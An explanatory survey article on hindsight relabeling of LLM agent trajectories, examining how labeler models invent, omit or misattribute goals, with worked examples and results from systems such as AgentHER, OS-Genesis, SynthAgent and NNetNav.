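# Labeling-model errors in hindsight-relabeled agent demonstrations and rewards

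## How agent runs are given goals after the fact

Hindsight relabeling is a method of making training data for AI agents. Developers take the record of a finished run, find a task that the run could count as completing, and store the two together as if the task had come first. In the robotics research that made the method popular, a line of code could work out the task from the positions of objects. For agents that browse the web or operate a computer, the task has to be a sentence. A language model, called the labeler, usually writes this sentence and can write one that doesn't match the run.

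A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model act. The model receives a web page or a screenshot, outputs an action such as a click or some typing, receives the resulting page, and repeats this until it stops. A trajectory is the step-by-step record of what the agent observed and did. In a hypothetical trajectory, an agent searches a shop's website for a kettle, opens the third result, scrolls down the product page, opens the returns policy and stops.

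An agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action, given its task and what it has observed. Developers improve a policy in two main ways. In imitation training, they collect demonstrations, each pairing a task with a trajectory that serves as an example of carrying it out, and adjust the model to give the demonstrated action a higher probability at every step. This procedure doesn't check whether the actions served the task, so a wrong pair influences the model as much as a right one. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks itself and receives a reward, a number that scores the attempt. The simplest reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Few real websites come with code that can compute even that, so developers often use a trajectory reward model, which scores a whole trajectory against a task. Training a trajectory reward model also requires pairs of tasks and trajectories.

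Agents produce trajectories much faster than anyone can find tasks for them. Some trajectories come from free exploration with no task, and others failed the task they were given. According to *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026), standard pipelines discard 60 to 75 percent of collected runs as failures. That figure dates from when OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 14 to 20 percent of the tasks in WebArena, a test for web agents. If the kettle agent was supposed to buy a kettle, its run would count as a failure, but it would still be a good example of how to reach a returns policy.

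### Storing a miss as a hit

The standard reference for relabeling goals in hindsight is *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), a paper from OpenAI. It gives the example of someone learning hockey who shoots a puck that misses the net on the right. A conventional learning algorithm learns almost nothing from the miss, even though the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Hindsight experience replay stores the shot twice, once as a failure to reach the original goal and once as a success at reaching the place where the puck went.

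This method relies on two assumptions. First, every goal g has a test f(s, g) that returns 1 when the state s satisfies the goal and 0 when it does not. Second, a mapping m gives, for every state, a goal that the state satisfies, so f(s, m(s)) = 1. For a robot arm that has to push a box to a target position, the state already includes the box's position, and m copies it. In the basic version, the algorithm replaces the original goal with m of the episode's last state, recomputes the rewards and stores every step again.

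The stored steps remain true under the new goal because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not how the world responds to them. The learning algorithm must be "off-policy", meaning it can learn from actions chosen for some other reason. Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrated hindsight replay on a toy problem in which an agent flips one bit at a time in a row of n bits to reach a target pattern. A standard algorithm solved it only up to n = 13, but with hindsight replay it solved rows of 50 bits.

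In this setting the relabeling cannot be wrong, because the mapping derives the new goal from the state and the test checks the goal against that same state. The new goal may still not have been worth reaching. For example, if the arm never touched the box, the run counts as a success at leaving the box where it was.

### When the goal has to be a sentence

The first attempts to use language kept the mapping but expressed the goals in words. In *ACTRCE*, Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent in rooms from the video game Doom. If the agent was told to go to the armor but ended up at a blue torch, a "teacher" program would supply the goal "Go to blue torch". The program had access to the emulator's internal state, so its sentences were reliable. Language still introduced something new, because the same state satisfies both "Reach a blue torch" and "Reach the largest blue object".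 In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a language model's own answers to reasoning questions. A script could again do the relabeling, because it depended only on whether the answer was correct.

Most environments offer no such script. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) instead showed untrained annotators short clips of a simulated robot that a person was steering around a table of objects, and asked what instruction would take the robot from the first frame to the last. Human labels are expensive, and Lynch and Sermanet paid for them on less than one percent of their data. For the rest, they used images as goals, which again needed no words.

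*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) replaced the annotator with a small neural network. The network learned from the agent's successful episodes, where the original instruction was known to fit, and then wrote instructions for the failed ones. By the end of training it got 78 percent of them right, and the agent did nearly as well as one with a perfect relabeler. To test how much error the method tolerates, Cideron and colleagues replaced each of the four object attributes in an instruction, such as color and size, with a wrong one at a fixed probability. At a probability of one half, only about one instruction in sixteen was entirely correct, but the agent still reached 80 percent of its performance with perfect labels. This result is encouraging, but the errors were random.

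When a pretrained model labels agent runs, the kind of mistakes it makes can matter more than how many it makes. In *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023) had an agent lift one of ten objects in a simulated house about 10,000 times and asked Flamingo, a vision-language model from DeepMind, to name the object in each final image. About 55 percent of its answers contained the right name. After imitation training on these labels, the agent lifted the requested object 64 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for an agent trained on true labels. When the researchers added 32 worked examples to Flamingo's prompt, label accuracy rose to 77 percent, but the agent's success rate fell to 53 percent. Without the examples, Flamingo's wrong answers had mostly named none of the ten objects, and they did little damage. With the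 examples, it nearly always named one of the ten, sometimes an object in the background, so the agent could learn to lift a plane when told to "lift a racket".

Sumers and colleagues give two reasons why the original scheme fails when goals are expressed in language: several instructions can fit the same state, and nobody knows how to compute even one of them from it. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which relabels robots' failed attempts, adds a third that may matter more in practice. A model asked to describe a run will usually produce some instruction, even when the robot only moved by accident. The original mapping m could always return a goal because one always existed, but a run may not have accomplished anything that an instruction could describe. Xu and colleagues therefore let their labeler reply that a run accomplished nothing.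 Labeling errors are no reason to give up on relabeling, because their method can work very well. A physical robot arm went from 0 to 56 percent success within 160 attempts, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached 22 percent.

There is also a difference in what the words did. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, study cars that follow spoken directions, and compare an instruction L given before a turn with a label L′ written after it. Call the driver's action A and the situation S. An instruction given beforehand can influence the action. A label written afterwards cannot, and so

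P(A | do(L′), S) = P(A | S),

where "do" means that someone steps in and sets the label by hand. The label still predicts the action, because whoever wrote it had watched the action happen: P(A | L′, S) generally differs from P(A | S). A training file looks the same in both cases, a situation with some words and an action. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer do not conclude that training on hindsight labels is a mistake, and they have yet to run their planned comparison of models trained on the two kinds. But the point carries over to agents on the web. When a person asks for the returns policy and an agent finds it, the request shaped every click. When a labeler writes "find the returns policy" under a finished run, no click was made for the sake of that sentence, and any fit between the two has to come from the labeler.

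### Four labels for the kettle run

Suppose four labelers read the trajectory from the shop and each writes a task for it.

- "Find the returns policy for this kettle." This is faithful. The agent searched, reached a kettle, opened the policy and stopped there.
- "Find the cheapest kettle with free returns." The run does not support this. The agent opened the third result without comparing a single price, and it looked at the returns terms of one product only.
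- "Vet the seller before buying." Here the labeler has invented a purpose. Every action is compatible with it, and also with an agent that was clicking around. Nothing in the run shows an intention to buy or a verdict on the seller.
- "Open a product page." True and trivial. The agent had done this by its second action, and the label leaves everything after that unexplained.

A hindsight label is valid when the trajectory correctly and completely carries it out. The first label passes and the second fails. The third is harder to judge because its error concerns a motive that no screenshot shows. The fourth passes on a literal reading, but a dataset full of such labels would be nearly useless despite being accurate.

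### Describing a run and proposing a task

The label about the cheapest kettle is a bad description of the run but a fine suggestion for what to try next. Whether it counts as an error depends on what is done with the label, which varies between relabeling systems.

In one design, the labeler receives a finished trajectory and writes a task that describes it. The pair goes into the training set with the trajectory unchanged. In the other design, the labeler receives a fragment, perhaps a single click with the screens before and after, and proposes a task that the fragment might belong to. An agent then attempts that task from the start, and the new run goes into the training set. *OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known system of this second kind.

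The literature does not always distinguish describing from proposing. A survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), calls any method "reverse synthesis" if agents explore first and a model then derives tasks from the observations or trajectories, and finds it particularly common for agents that work through graphical interfaces. *ANCHOR* (2026) distinguishes task-driven methods, which start from an explicit task, from interaction-driven ones, which start from free exploration. Describing and proposing are both interaction-driven in this sense.

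Describing and proposing labelers fail in different ways. A describing labeler can write a false description, and because nothing further happens in the environment, no later event can expose the mistake. A proposed task can hardly be false, but it may be impossible (the shop may not offer free returns), or the agent may fail at it, which leaves a sensible task attached to a failed run. *BAGEL* (2024) notes that an explored trajectory may not match any reasonable instruction and that a proposed instruction may have no feasible trajectory. In its method for addressing both problems, a model labels a trajectory, an agent attempts the labeled task, and the model labels the new attempt, repeating until a scoring model accepts the pair or the steps run out.

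Some systems both relabel a run and execute the new task. The system in *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025), which builds a written knowledge base from an agent's past runs, relabels a failed run and then has the agent attempt the new task. The second run may not follow the first. Execution gives the system evidence that it would lack if it only described past runs, but the system still needs a way to decide whether the attempt succeeded. *MobileWeave* (2026) observes that several methods for phone agents infer tasks from what the interface shows and typically keep a candidate task after an agent has executed it or a model has approved it.

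### AgentHER, stage by stage

Ding's AgentHER is a describing system with unusually complete documentation, including its prompts. It turns failed runs into training data without using the environment again. Processing 3,000 failed WebArena runs cost about three dollars in model calls and yielded 2,144 accepted pairs. One of Ding's examples uses GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The task was to list a user's open issues that had gone 30 days without an update. The agent opened a list of 11 open issues, filtered it to the 8 updated within the past 30 days, and reported that there were 8 open issues, all recent and none stale.

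The first stage detects the failure and sorts the run into one of six types (incomplete, constraint violation, wrong result, tool error, hallucination, off-topic). It also decides whether anything in the run is worth recovering and assigns a weight between 0 and 1, with lower weights for more serious errors. Runs with weights below 0.3 are dropped. This stage classified the GitLab run as a constraint violation, on the grounds that no issue met the 30-day condition, and treated the error as mild, with a weight of 0.82.

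The next step is outcome extraction, in which a model or a set of simple rules lists what the agent achieved and the main facts it observed. The model's prompt requires strict factuality and forbids inference. This list is the labeler's only information about the run. Because it records achievements, it tends to omit steps that led nowhere and comparisons the agent never made.

The labeler, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, then receives the list along with the original task as a guide to style. It is instructed to "write a NEW user prompt that makes the trajectory a PERFECT, SUCCESSFUL execution", which presupposes that such a prompt exists. The new prompt must be a plausible user request, the trajectory must satisfy every assertion in it, and its complexity must match that of the original task. When a run achieved little, matching the original complexity pushes the labeler to describe a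 harder task than the agent completed. If the kettle agent had started from an elaborate shopping request, for example, its label would have to be elaborate too. The labeler reports a confidence between 0 and 1 and may mark its own output as invalid. If it does, the system asks again, up to three times in total, with more randomness in the later attempts. For the GitLab run, the labeler wrote a request to list all the user's open issues with their labels and last-updated dates.

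A model from a different company, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, does the verification. It receives the proposed task and the full trajectory, and is told to be conservative and not to defer to the labeler. Normally both models must report confidence above a threshold, which worked best at 0.5. Ding's formal definition of a valid hindsight goal also has two parts. The observations must support every factual claim in the label, and two model judges must each be confident that the run is a success. The second condition makes validity depend partly on the models' judgment. If no attempt passes both models, the published algorithm uses the best label for which the labeler's own confidence reached 80 percent of the threshold, even if the verifier never assessed that label.

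Both models approved the GitLab label, with confidences of 0.86 and 0.91, on the grounds that the run had returned 11 issues with the required details. But if 11 issues were open and 8 of them were recent, 3 were stale, so the agent had drawn a false conclusion from its own filter, and the first stage had repeated it. Under the new task, the agent opens the right list but then applies an unrequested filter and reports 8 open issues instead of 11. That is hard to call a correct and complete execution, yet the paper presents this pair as a success. One example cannot establish an error rate, and the human raters in Ding's audit accepted about 97 percent of the WebArena pairs that had survived filtering.

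The last stage packages the accepted pairs for training. For imitation training, the new task becomes the user's message, and the agent's reasoning and actions become the reply. The weight from the first stage scales how much each pair counts. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of better and worse examples, so the same trajectory is used as the preferred example under the new task and the rejected example under the original task. A mistaken label therefore enters both the imitation data and the preference data. On WebArena tasks that Ding had held back for testing, a small Qwen model scored 26.5 percent when trained on the whole package, compared with 17.8 percent when trained on the successful runs alone.

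## Labels that name goals the trajectory does not support

Labelers rarely see everything that happened in a run. AgentHER's labeler reads only a list of outcomes, and others see cropped screenshots or a single click. Each still has to write a complete task, and a language model tends to fill in missing details with what users of that type of site usually want.

The label "Find the cheapest kettle with free returns" contains three claims about the kettle run. The search supports "kettle". Nothing supports "cheapest", since the agent compared no prices. "Free returns" is harder to assess. The trajectory includes the returns policy, and returns may well be free, but the agent opened the policy only after picking the kettle, so the terms cannot have guided its choice.

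Labelers can easily mistake a property of the final result for a condition of the search. *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri et al., 2024) gives an example with human annotators. A user was asked to book a truck with 12-inch wheels and picked the only such truck on the page. It was also the cheapest, and both annotators wrote that the goal was to book the cheapest truck. Their label is true of the outcome, but an agent that imitates the run could learn to answer a request for the cheapest truck without comparing prices.

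### What drops out before the labeler reads the run

Berkovitch and colleagues used Mind2Web, a collection of recordings of people carrying out set tasks on popular websites. Half of its screenshots are at least 4,200 pixels tall, and a fifth are over 7,000. Models did worse with the full images, so the researchers cropped each one to the area around the element the person had clicked. On a page of search results, the crop can keep the chosen product but remove the other products, their prices and the sorting menu, so the labeler cannot check whether the chosen product was the cheapest.

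Summaries lose information too. *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-stage labeler built from models small enough to run on a phone. The first stage summarizes each step of a run, with the neighboring steps as context. The second reads only the summaries and writes a goal. On Mind2Web, the summaries omitted 16 percent of the facts in the true goals, and the second stage lost 18 percent of the remaining facts.

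The second stage also learned to add details that the summaries did not support, because the researchers had at first trained it on pairs of summaries and true goals, and the goals often contained details missing from the summaries. The researchers then had a language model delete the unsupported details from each training goal. The share of the labeler's claims that agreed with the true goal rose from 76 to 81 percent, while the share of the true goal that those claims covered fell from 77 to 75 percent. Asking the first stage about the user's intent similarly produced so much speculation that the researchers gave speculation its own output field and discarded that field.

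Some of the guessing comes from how the task was defined. Berkovitch and colleagues asked for the most likely goal behind each run, which suits a phone assistant trying to anticipate its owner. But a training label should name a goal that the run carries out, and the run may not carry out the most likely one.

### How much models invent and how much they omit

Recordings such as those in Mind2Web can be used to measure these errors because each task was set before its trajectory was recorded. Researchers can hide the task, ask a model to infer it from the trajectory, and compare the model's label with the original. Berkovitch and colleagues had an annotator check whether the trajectory fulfilled the label and whether the label matched the original task. Two tasks match if each satisfies the other, and task A satisfies task B if every reasonable trajectory that fulfills A also fulfills B.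 Buying the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh satisfies buying a train ticket to Edinburgh, but buying any ticket there doesn't satisfy buying the earliest one, so the two tasks don't match.

The study covered about 100 runs from Mind2Web and 100 from a set of Android phone recordings. For comparison, two people wrote labels for 50 runs from each source.

| Labeler | Label matches true goal, web | Label matches true goal, Android | Run fulfills label, web | Run fulfills label, Android |
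|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 76% | all | all |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 59% | 86% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 57% | 87% | 88% |

The last two columns matter most for hindsight relabeling. Between 12 and 22 percent of the models' labels named a task that the run did not carry out, which is a raw error rate. The material was also favorable, because people with a definite task had produced the runs and the researchers had discarded recordings in which the run missed its goal. Failed or aimless agent runs probably give a labeler less information.

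A label that fails to match the true goal may still be valid, since one run can fulfill several tasks. GPT-4 Turbo often wrote tasks that were too broad, and 12 percent of its web labels began with "Navigate". Gemini usually captured the gist but got dates, numbers or places wrong. On phones, both models often misjudged whether a setting had ended up on or off, a mistake that people did not make when the goal was specific. The human mismatches mostly came from ambiguous runs. For example, when the task was to turn on WiFi and it was already on, the recording showed only someone opening the WiFi settings. That was not enough for any labeler to identify the original goal, and the annotators wrote a label about viewing the settings.

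A verdict on the whole label cannot separate inventions from omissions. Caduri, Efros and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Fact*, therefore split the label and the true goal into single facts and compare them in both directions:

fact precision = (facts in the label that the true goal implies) / (all facts in the label)

fact recall = (facts in the true goal that the label implies) / (all facts in the true goal)

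Invented claims lower fact precision, and omissions lower fact recall. Suppose the kettle agent's true goal was to find the returns policy for a kettle. The label "Find the cheapest kettle with free returns" contains three facts, which are that the item is a kettle, that it should be the cheapest, and that returns should be free. The true goal implies only the first, so the label's fact precision is 1/3. The true goal contains two facts, which are that the item is a kettle and that the agent should find its returns policy. The label implies only the first, so its fact recall is 1/2.

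A language model does the splitting and comparing, so the scores are approximate. On 36 pairs that people had also scored fact by fact, a combined score correlated at 0.78 with the human one. On the simpler question of whether two goals match, agreement with people was moderate, with a kappa of 0.51 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

Cohen and colleagues applied this measure to several labelers. On Mind2Web, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a fact precision of 77 percent and a fact recall of 75 percent. On AndroidControl, another collection of phone recordings, the figures were 61 and 77 percent. The low precision on AndroidControl came partly from errors in the reference goals, rather than from Gemini inventing facts. Some reference goals described things that never happened in the recording, such as deleting emails from a sender who had sent none. When experts rewrote the goals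 for 100 of these runs, Gemini's fact precision on them rose from 62 to 69 percent and its fact recall from 75 to 86 percent.

Even with good references, a labeler can add a fact that is missing from the true goal without inventing it. Of the facts in the two-stage labeler's goals on Mind2Web, 8 percent appeared in none of the summaries, so the second stage had made them up. Of the facts that did appear in the summaries, 20 percent were missing from the true goal. Some of these came from misread screens, while others were correct but irrelevant. Together, the two shares imply a fact precision of about 74 percent, lower than the 81 percent reported for the same system, and the paper does not explain the difference. In a manual check of 20 examples, the researchers counted 14 omissions, 6 misread screens and 4 inventions.

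Omissions were thus the more common error, and they do less harm in relabeling. A label that leaves out a shirt's color is vague, but the run still satisfies it, whereas adding a color nobody selected makes the label invalid. Cohen and colleagues give no human score for fact precision or recall, but they suggest that the rates at which human labels matched the true goal, 80 and 76 percent, are a practical ceiling for the task.

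A later benchmark, *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), uses less tidy behavior. It contains logs from 90 phone users who typed a short statement of their intention when they switched apps. Models had to divide a stream of actions into separate intentions and describe each one. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best among the models without special training, but its descriptions had an average similarity of only 0.32 to the users' own statements, where identical texts score 1. Small models trained on the benchmark's data reached 0.47 to 0.50. The similarity score does not show which facts were wrong, and most of the models without special training had already failed to find where one intention ended and the next began.

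*GUIDE* (2026) recorded 120 demonstrations by novices who thought aloud while working in ten programs, which gives evidence of intent that a screen recording lacks. Eight models reached only 44.6 percent accuracy at recognizing the user's type of behavior and 55.0 percent at predicting what help the user needed. Giving the models context about the user raised their accuracy at predicting help by up to 50.2 percentage points, so much of the shortfall seems to come from missing information rather than weak reasoning.

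Apart from GUIDE, these studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the 12 to 22 percent range is not a reliable estimate of a current labeler's error rate. Stronger models will misread fewer screens, but they will do no better on the WiFi recording because it doesn't contain the necessary information.

### A task from a single click

OS-Genesis gives its labeler much less than a whole run. A program first explores an app or website by rule, working through its buttons, menus and links, and calls on GPT-4o only when a field needs text. Each action yields a triple ⟨s_pre, a, s_post⟩, which consists of the screen before the action, the action, and the screen after it. GPT-4o then converts the triple into a task in two steps:

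f_low: ⟨s_pre, a, s_post⟩ → τ_low

f_high: τ_low → τ_high

The low-level instruction τ_low restates the action, for example "click the dropdown to display options". Sun and colleagues describe the high-level task τ_high as a broader objective that "could plausibly encompass it", such as configuring the application's settings. An agent then attempts the high-level task, and a trajectory reward model scores the attempt.

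The first step has good evidence, since two screenshots show what the click did. The second has very little. Take the moment when the kettle agent opens the third search result. The same click could belong to buying the kettle, reading its reviews, checking its capacity or finding the returns policy. Bayes' rule shows what decides between these tasks. For a click c and a possible task τ,

P(τ | c) ∝ P(c | τ) · P(τ).

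If all four tasks make the click about equally likely, P(c | τ) does not help to choose among them. The choice then depends on P(τ), the model's prior probability for each task, so the label describes a typical shopper and contains almost no information about this run.

The prompts encourage further invention by asking the model to "envision" a task and requiring specifics such as file names and times. The version for websites adds that the instruction "should be creative". The resulting web instructions average 19.7 words, compared with 11.8 for tasks that GPT-4o proposed from a site's opening page. Yet the runs that carry out these longer instructions average only 4.5 steps, compared with 8.7 for the GPT-4o tasks. Sun and colleagues regard the extra length as useful detail, and it may be, but it also means that each instruction contains more claims, all based on one interaction.

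The method still works better than proposing tasks without any interaction. On AndroidWorld, a test for phone agents, a small Qwen model trained on OS-Genesis data succeeded at 17.4 percent of tasks, while the best alternative that proposed tasks without exploring reached 9.8 percent. OS-Genesis tasks also trained better agents than 500 tasks written by people, when GPT-4o carried out both sets. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to human tasks that did not always fit the state of the app. OS-Genesis proposes a task after seeing the result of one click, so the task is at least tied to something the app can do.

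### Correcting the task during the run

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SynthAgent* that because the labeler has only one step as context for these proposals, it often writes goals that involve elements the site doesn't have or states it can't reach. An example would be a task about the latest order on an account with no orders.

Their system keeps the single-click proposals but chooses the clicks more carefully. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sorts the elements of each page into functional groups such as search, account management and shopping, and the system tries up to two new elements from each group. This prevents a long product list from dominating the exploration. GPT-4.1 then proposes a task from each triple, using a prompt adapted from OS-Genesis, and an agent attempts it. During the attempt, the system looks for a conflict between the task τ_t and the history h_t of what the agent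 has observed and done:

C(h_t, τ_t) = ¬ExistsUI(h_t, τ_t) ∨ MissingArgs(h_t, τ_t) ∨ Stall(h_t)

The first condition holds when the task depends on something that the site lacks or contradicts. The second holds when the task omits a necessary detail that the history can't supply, such as the username for a login. The third holds when three actions in a row change nothing, or when the agent runs into the same navigation or error loop twice. If any condition holds, GPT-4.1 rewrites the task by adding missing details, replacing nonexistent items with real ones, or reducing the goal to something achievable, while keeping the same general kind of task.

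In one example, the task was to sort search results for vitamin supplements by price and find the cheapest. The site failed to open the intended subcategory, so GPT-4.1 changed the task to finding the product with the lowest listed price in the whole "Health & Household" category.

This test catches impossible tasks well but can miss unsupported ones. Suppose an agent is asked to find the cheapest kettle with free returns. It opens the third result, reads the returns policy and declares success without comparing any prices. The site has kettles, the task includes every necessary detail, and the agent never stalled, so none of the three conditions holds.

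### The cost of changing the goal midway

Rewriting a task during a run creates a new problem, which Wang and colleagues identify as the central trade-off of such systems. Checking the task against the site removes impossible goals, but the agent has already taken some steps toward the old goal. Imitation training then pairs every action in the run with the final task τ*:

L = −Σ_t log p_θ(a_t | τ*, o_≤t, a_<t),

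where o_≤t stands for the observations so far and a_<t for the earlier actions. If the rewrite happens at step k, the agent chose the actions before k for a different task. The system has in effect relabeled the first part of the run in hindsight. In the vitamin example, a model could learn to start by looking for vitamins when someone asks about the whole health and household category.

To deal with this, SynthAgent edits each finished trajectory. GPT-4.1 reads the final task and the full trajectory, and without returning to the website, it may delete steps, reorder them, discard the trajectory or leave it unchanged. Deletions made up 39 percent of its decisions and reorderings less than 2 percent.

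Explorer, a 2025 rival to SynthAgent, starts with a vague task based on a site's homepage and refines it at every step. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Explorer changed the task 8.6 times per run, against 2.0 times for SynthAgent. Explorer exceeded the 30-step limit in 68.3 percent of runs. For SynthAgent, the paper's text gives 6.3 percent, but a table gives 9.2 percent before the trajectories were edited and zero afterwards. The researchers also had GPT-5.1 grade the data out of 100 and trained the same small Qwen model on each dataset. Without this training, the model solved 8.8 percent of WebArena tasks.

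| Training data | Task quality | Trajectory quality | WebArena success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Genesis | 56.9 | 52.0 | 13.3% |
| Explorer | 73.1 | 36.4 | 4.4% |
| SynthAgent | 72.6 | 82.6 | 20.8% |
| SynthAgent without task rewriting | 68.5 | 70.2 | 15.9% |
| SynthAgent without trajectory editing | 72.0 | 68.7 | 16.8% |

Explorer's tasks are as good as SynthAgent's, but its trajectories are the worst in the table, and training on them halved the model's success rate. The trade-off predicts this pattern. However, the comparison comes from a competitor. Wang and colleagues rebuilt Explorer with GPT-4.1 and added login support, but they say they inspected its runs and traced the failures to its design.

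The ablations support both kinds of correction only weakly. WebArena success was 15.9 percent without task rewriting and also 15.9 percent without either correction, so editing trajectories had no measurable benefit unless the tasks were fixed first. With 226 test tasks, the gap between 20.8 and 15.9 percent is eleven tasks, too few to rank the components with confidence. Most of SynthAgent's advantage over OS-Genesis in task quality was present before any rewriting, which suggests that it came from more careful exploration. SynthAgent also outperformed OS-Genesis on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites. Its trained model averaged 23.6 percent across three model judges, compared with 16.6 percent for OS-Genesis and 24.6 percent for GPT-4.1 itself.

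Completion rates roughly indicate how often single-click proposals go wrong. Without task rewriting, GPT-4.1 judged that only 47.4 percent of runs had completed their task, although some of the failures were surely the agent's fault. With rewriting, the figure was 73.8 percent. Trajectory editing then raised it to 96.5 percent, which is odd because this step never interacts with the website and discards almost nothing. Part of the gain is legitimate, since an agent may reach its goal and then continue past it. But the editing prompt also lets GPT-4.1 write a run's final answer, and instructs it to replace the agent's decision to give up with a completed ending if success is "achievable".

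In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent had to find the cheapest product in an electronics category by sorting the results by price. The sorting control did not respond, and the agent spent 19 steps on it without progress. The edited version keeps 9 steps, drops the repeated attempts and ends in success. It is unclear from the description whether the list was ever sorted. If it was not, the editing step turned a failed attempt into a demonstration of finding the cheapest product.

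## Labels that read a purpose into aimless actions

The label "Vet the seller before buying" fits every step of the kettle run, but if the run came from free exploration, the agent was not working toward a purchase.

### When "no goal" is not an allowed answer

Bayes' rule applies to a whole run just as it does to a single click. For a goal g and a trajectory τ,

P(g | τ) ∝ P(τ | g) · P(g).

The probability of each explanation is its product divided by the sum of the products for all the explanations considered. The probabilities therefore depend on which explanations are included, and one explanation should be that the agent had no goal.

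Suppose that 90 percent of the runs in a collection are aimless exploration, and that in the other 10 percent the agent was vetting a seller. An aimless agent produces a run like the kettle one with probability 0.2, and an agent vetting a seller does so with probability 0.6. Then

- vetting the seller: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06
- no goal: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- P(vetting the seller | τ) = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18) = 0.25

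The run is three times as likely under the goal as without one, but aimless runs are so common that the goal is probably still the wrong explanation, with a probability of 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18) = 0.25. If the prompt requires the labeling model to name a task, "no goal" is no longer an option, so the 0.18 drops out and the probability becomes 0.06 / 0.06 = 1. Even evidence against the goal wouldn't change this answer. If the two likelihoods were swapped, the correct probability would fall to about 0.04, but the forced answer would still be 1. When there are several candidate goals, the run still helps to choose among them, but their probabilities always add up to 1. A language model doesn't carry out this calculation, but a prompt that requires a task restricts its answers in the same way.

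Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, used Bayes' rule to infer goals from behavior while allowing for the possibility that there was no goal. They moved a triangle around a small grid with four colored balloons and compared two kinds of explanation for its path. The triangle was either an agent heading for a balloon, with some mistakes, or a device reacting by rule to whatever was in front of it. Each kind of explanation started with a probability of one half. A direct path to a balloon made the agent explanation almost certain, while 25 steps of running in circles made the device explanation almost certain. After 100 random moves, the probability of a device was 0.92. If the only possible explanations had been the four balloons, the same calculation would have attributed the random moves to an agent heading for one of them and making many mistakes.

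*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) distinguishes which goal a system is pursuing from the extent to which it is pursuing any goal. When a labeling model is prompted to name a task and must give one, its label addresses only which goal the agent was pursuing.

The simplest repair is to let the labeler answer "Nothing." For their robot videos, Xu and colleagues require this answer unless the gripper visibly touched an object, and they list signs of contact to look for, such as a change in the object's shadow. When they removed this option in one set of simulated tasks, idle runs became false examples of success and the robot learned more slowly. The option doesn't prevent every invented label. In one run the robot's task was to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the labeler wrote an instruction to pour the bottle's contents into the bowl.

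Almost every click by a web agent changes the page, so there is no test as simple as physical contact for whether an action had a purpose. An agent that opens a returns policy for a reason leaves the same record as one that opens it by chance.

### NNetNav, from persona to label

*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the successor to BAGEL, applies hindsight labeling to exploration of real websites. It uses one model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, for every job in the system, with a different prompt for each.

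An episode starts with a persona, a short description of someone who might use the site. The exploring model receives the persona, the current page and an account of its actions so far, and chooses one action at a time. It is prompted to simulate a task that such a person might perform, to take 4 to 40 actions, and to bear in mind that more interesting tasks typically involve more interaction. So the exploration isn't purely random, and a prior of 0.9 for "no goal" may be too high here. But the model never has to commit to a task, and Murty and colleagues describe the resulting actions as undirected.

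After each action, the model compares the page before and after and summarizes the change in a sentence or two. The labeler reads only these summaries. Its prompt describes an agent that has carried out a user's instruction, and the labeler has to "guess the instruction the user gave", although no user gave one. The labeler must also explain how the trajectory is a valid way to achieve the instruction before writing the instruction down. The prompt has no option for answering that there was no task.

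The next component, an outcome reward model, is responsible for rejecting labels. It is the same Llama model with a grading prompt, and it reads the proposed instruction and the summaries. Its verdict counts as 1 or 0, but the prompt asks for a grade from 1 to 5, where 4 means minor errors or a task more than 70 percent complete. If a 4 counts as a success, a label can pass even when the run left almost 30 percent of the task undone.

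The system labels and grades the run after every fourth action, up to the fortieth. If the grade is 0, the episode ends. If it is 1, the system stores the label and the run so far as a demonstration, then continues exploring. One episode can yield up to ten demonstrations, each containing the one before it. Murty and colleagues call this pruning. They base it on the idea that complex instructions consist of simpler ones, so a run that is working toward a useful task should amount to a sensible smaller task at each stage. In Stanford HAI's *An Open-Source AI Agent for Doing Tasks on the Web* (2025), Murty gives the example of searching for flights from San Francisco, then for flights from San Francisco to Boston, then booking the cheapest one.

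### What pruning can and cannot reject

Pruning allows for the possibility that the actions had no task, because although the labeler still has to invent one, a verdict of 0 discards it. In a smaller experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in every role, pruning ended over 60 percent of the WebArena episodes after 16 actions. On MiniWoB++, a set of simple artificial web pages, it ended 65 percent after only 4 actions, mostly because the actions had failed to execute.

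Failed actions are easy to recognize, but a series of clicks that succeed and serve no purpose is much harder. The same model does the labeling and the grading, using the same summaries and the same assumption that a user gave the instruction, so it will often approve the explanations it generates. Pruning may then select runs for which the model can easily generate a plausible purpose, whether or not the agent was pursuing one.

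Leniency also compounds over an episode. Suppose the grader wrongly approves the label of an aimless run with probability q at each check, independently of the other checks. Over ten checks, the expected number of false demonstrations from that run is

q + q² + … + q¹⁰.

The sum rises from about 1 at q = 0.5 to about 3.6 at q = 0.8, because each wrong approval also keeps the episode going until the next check.

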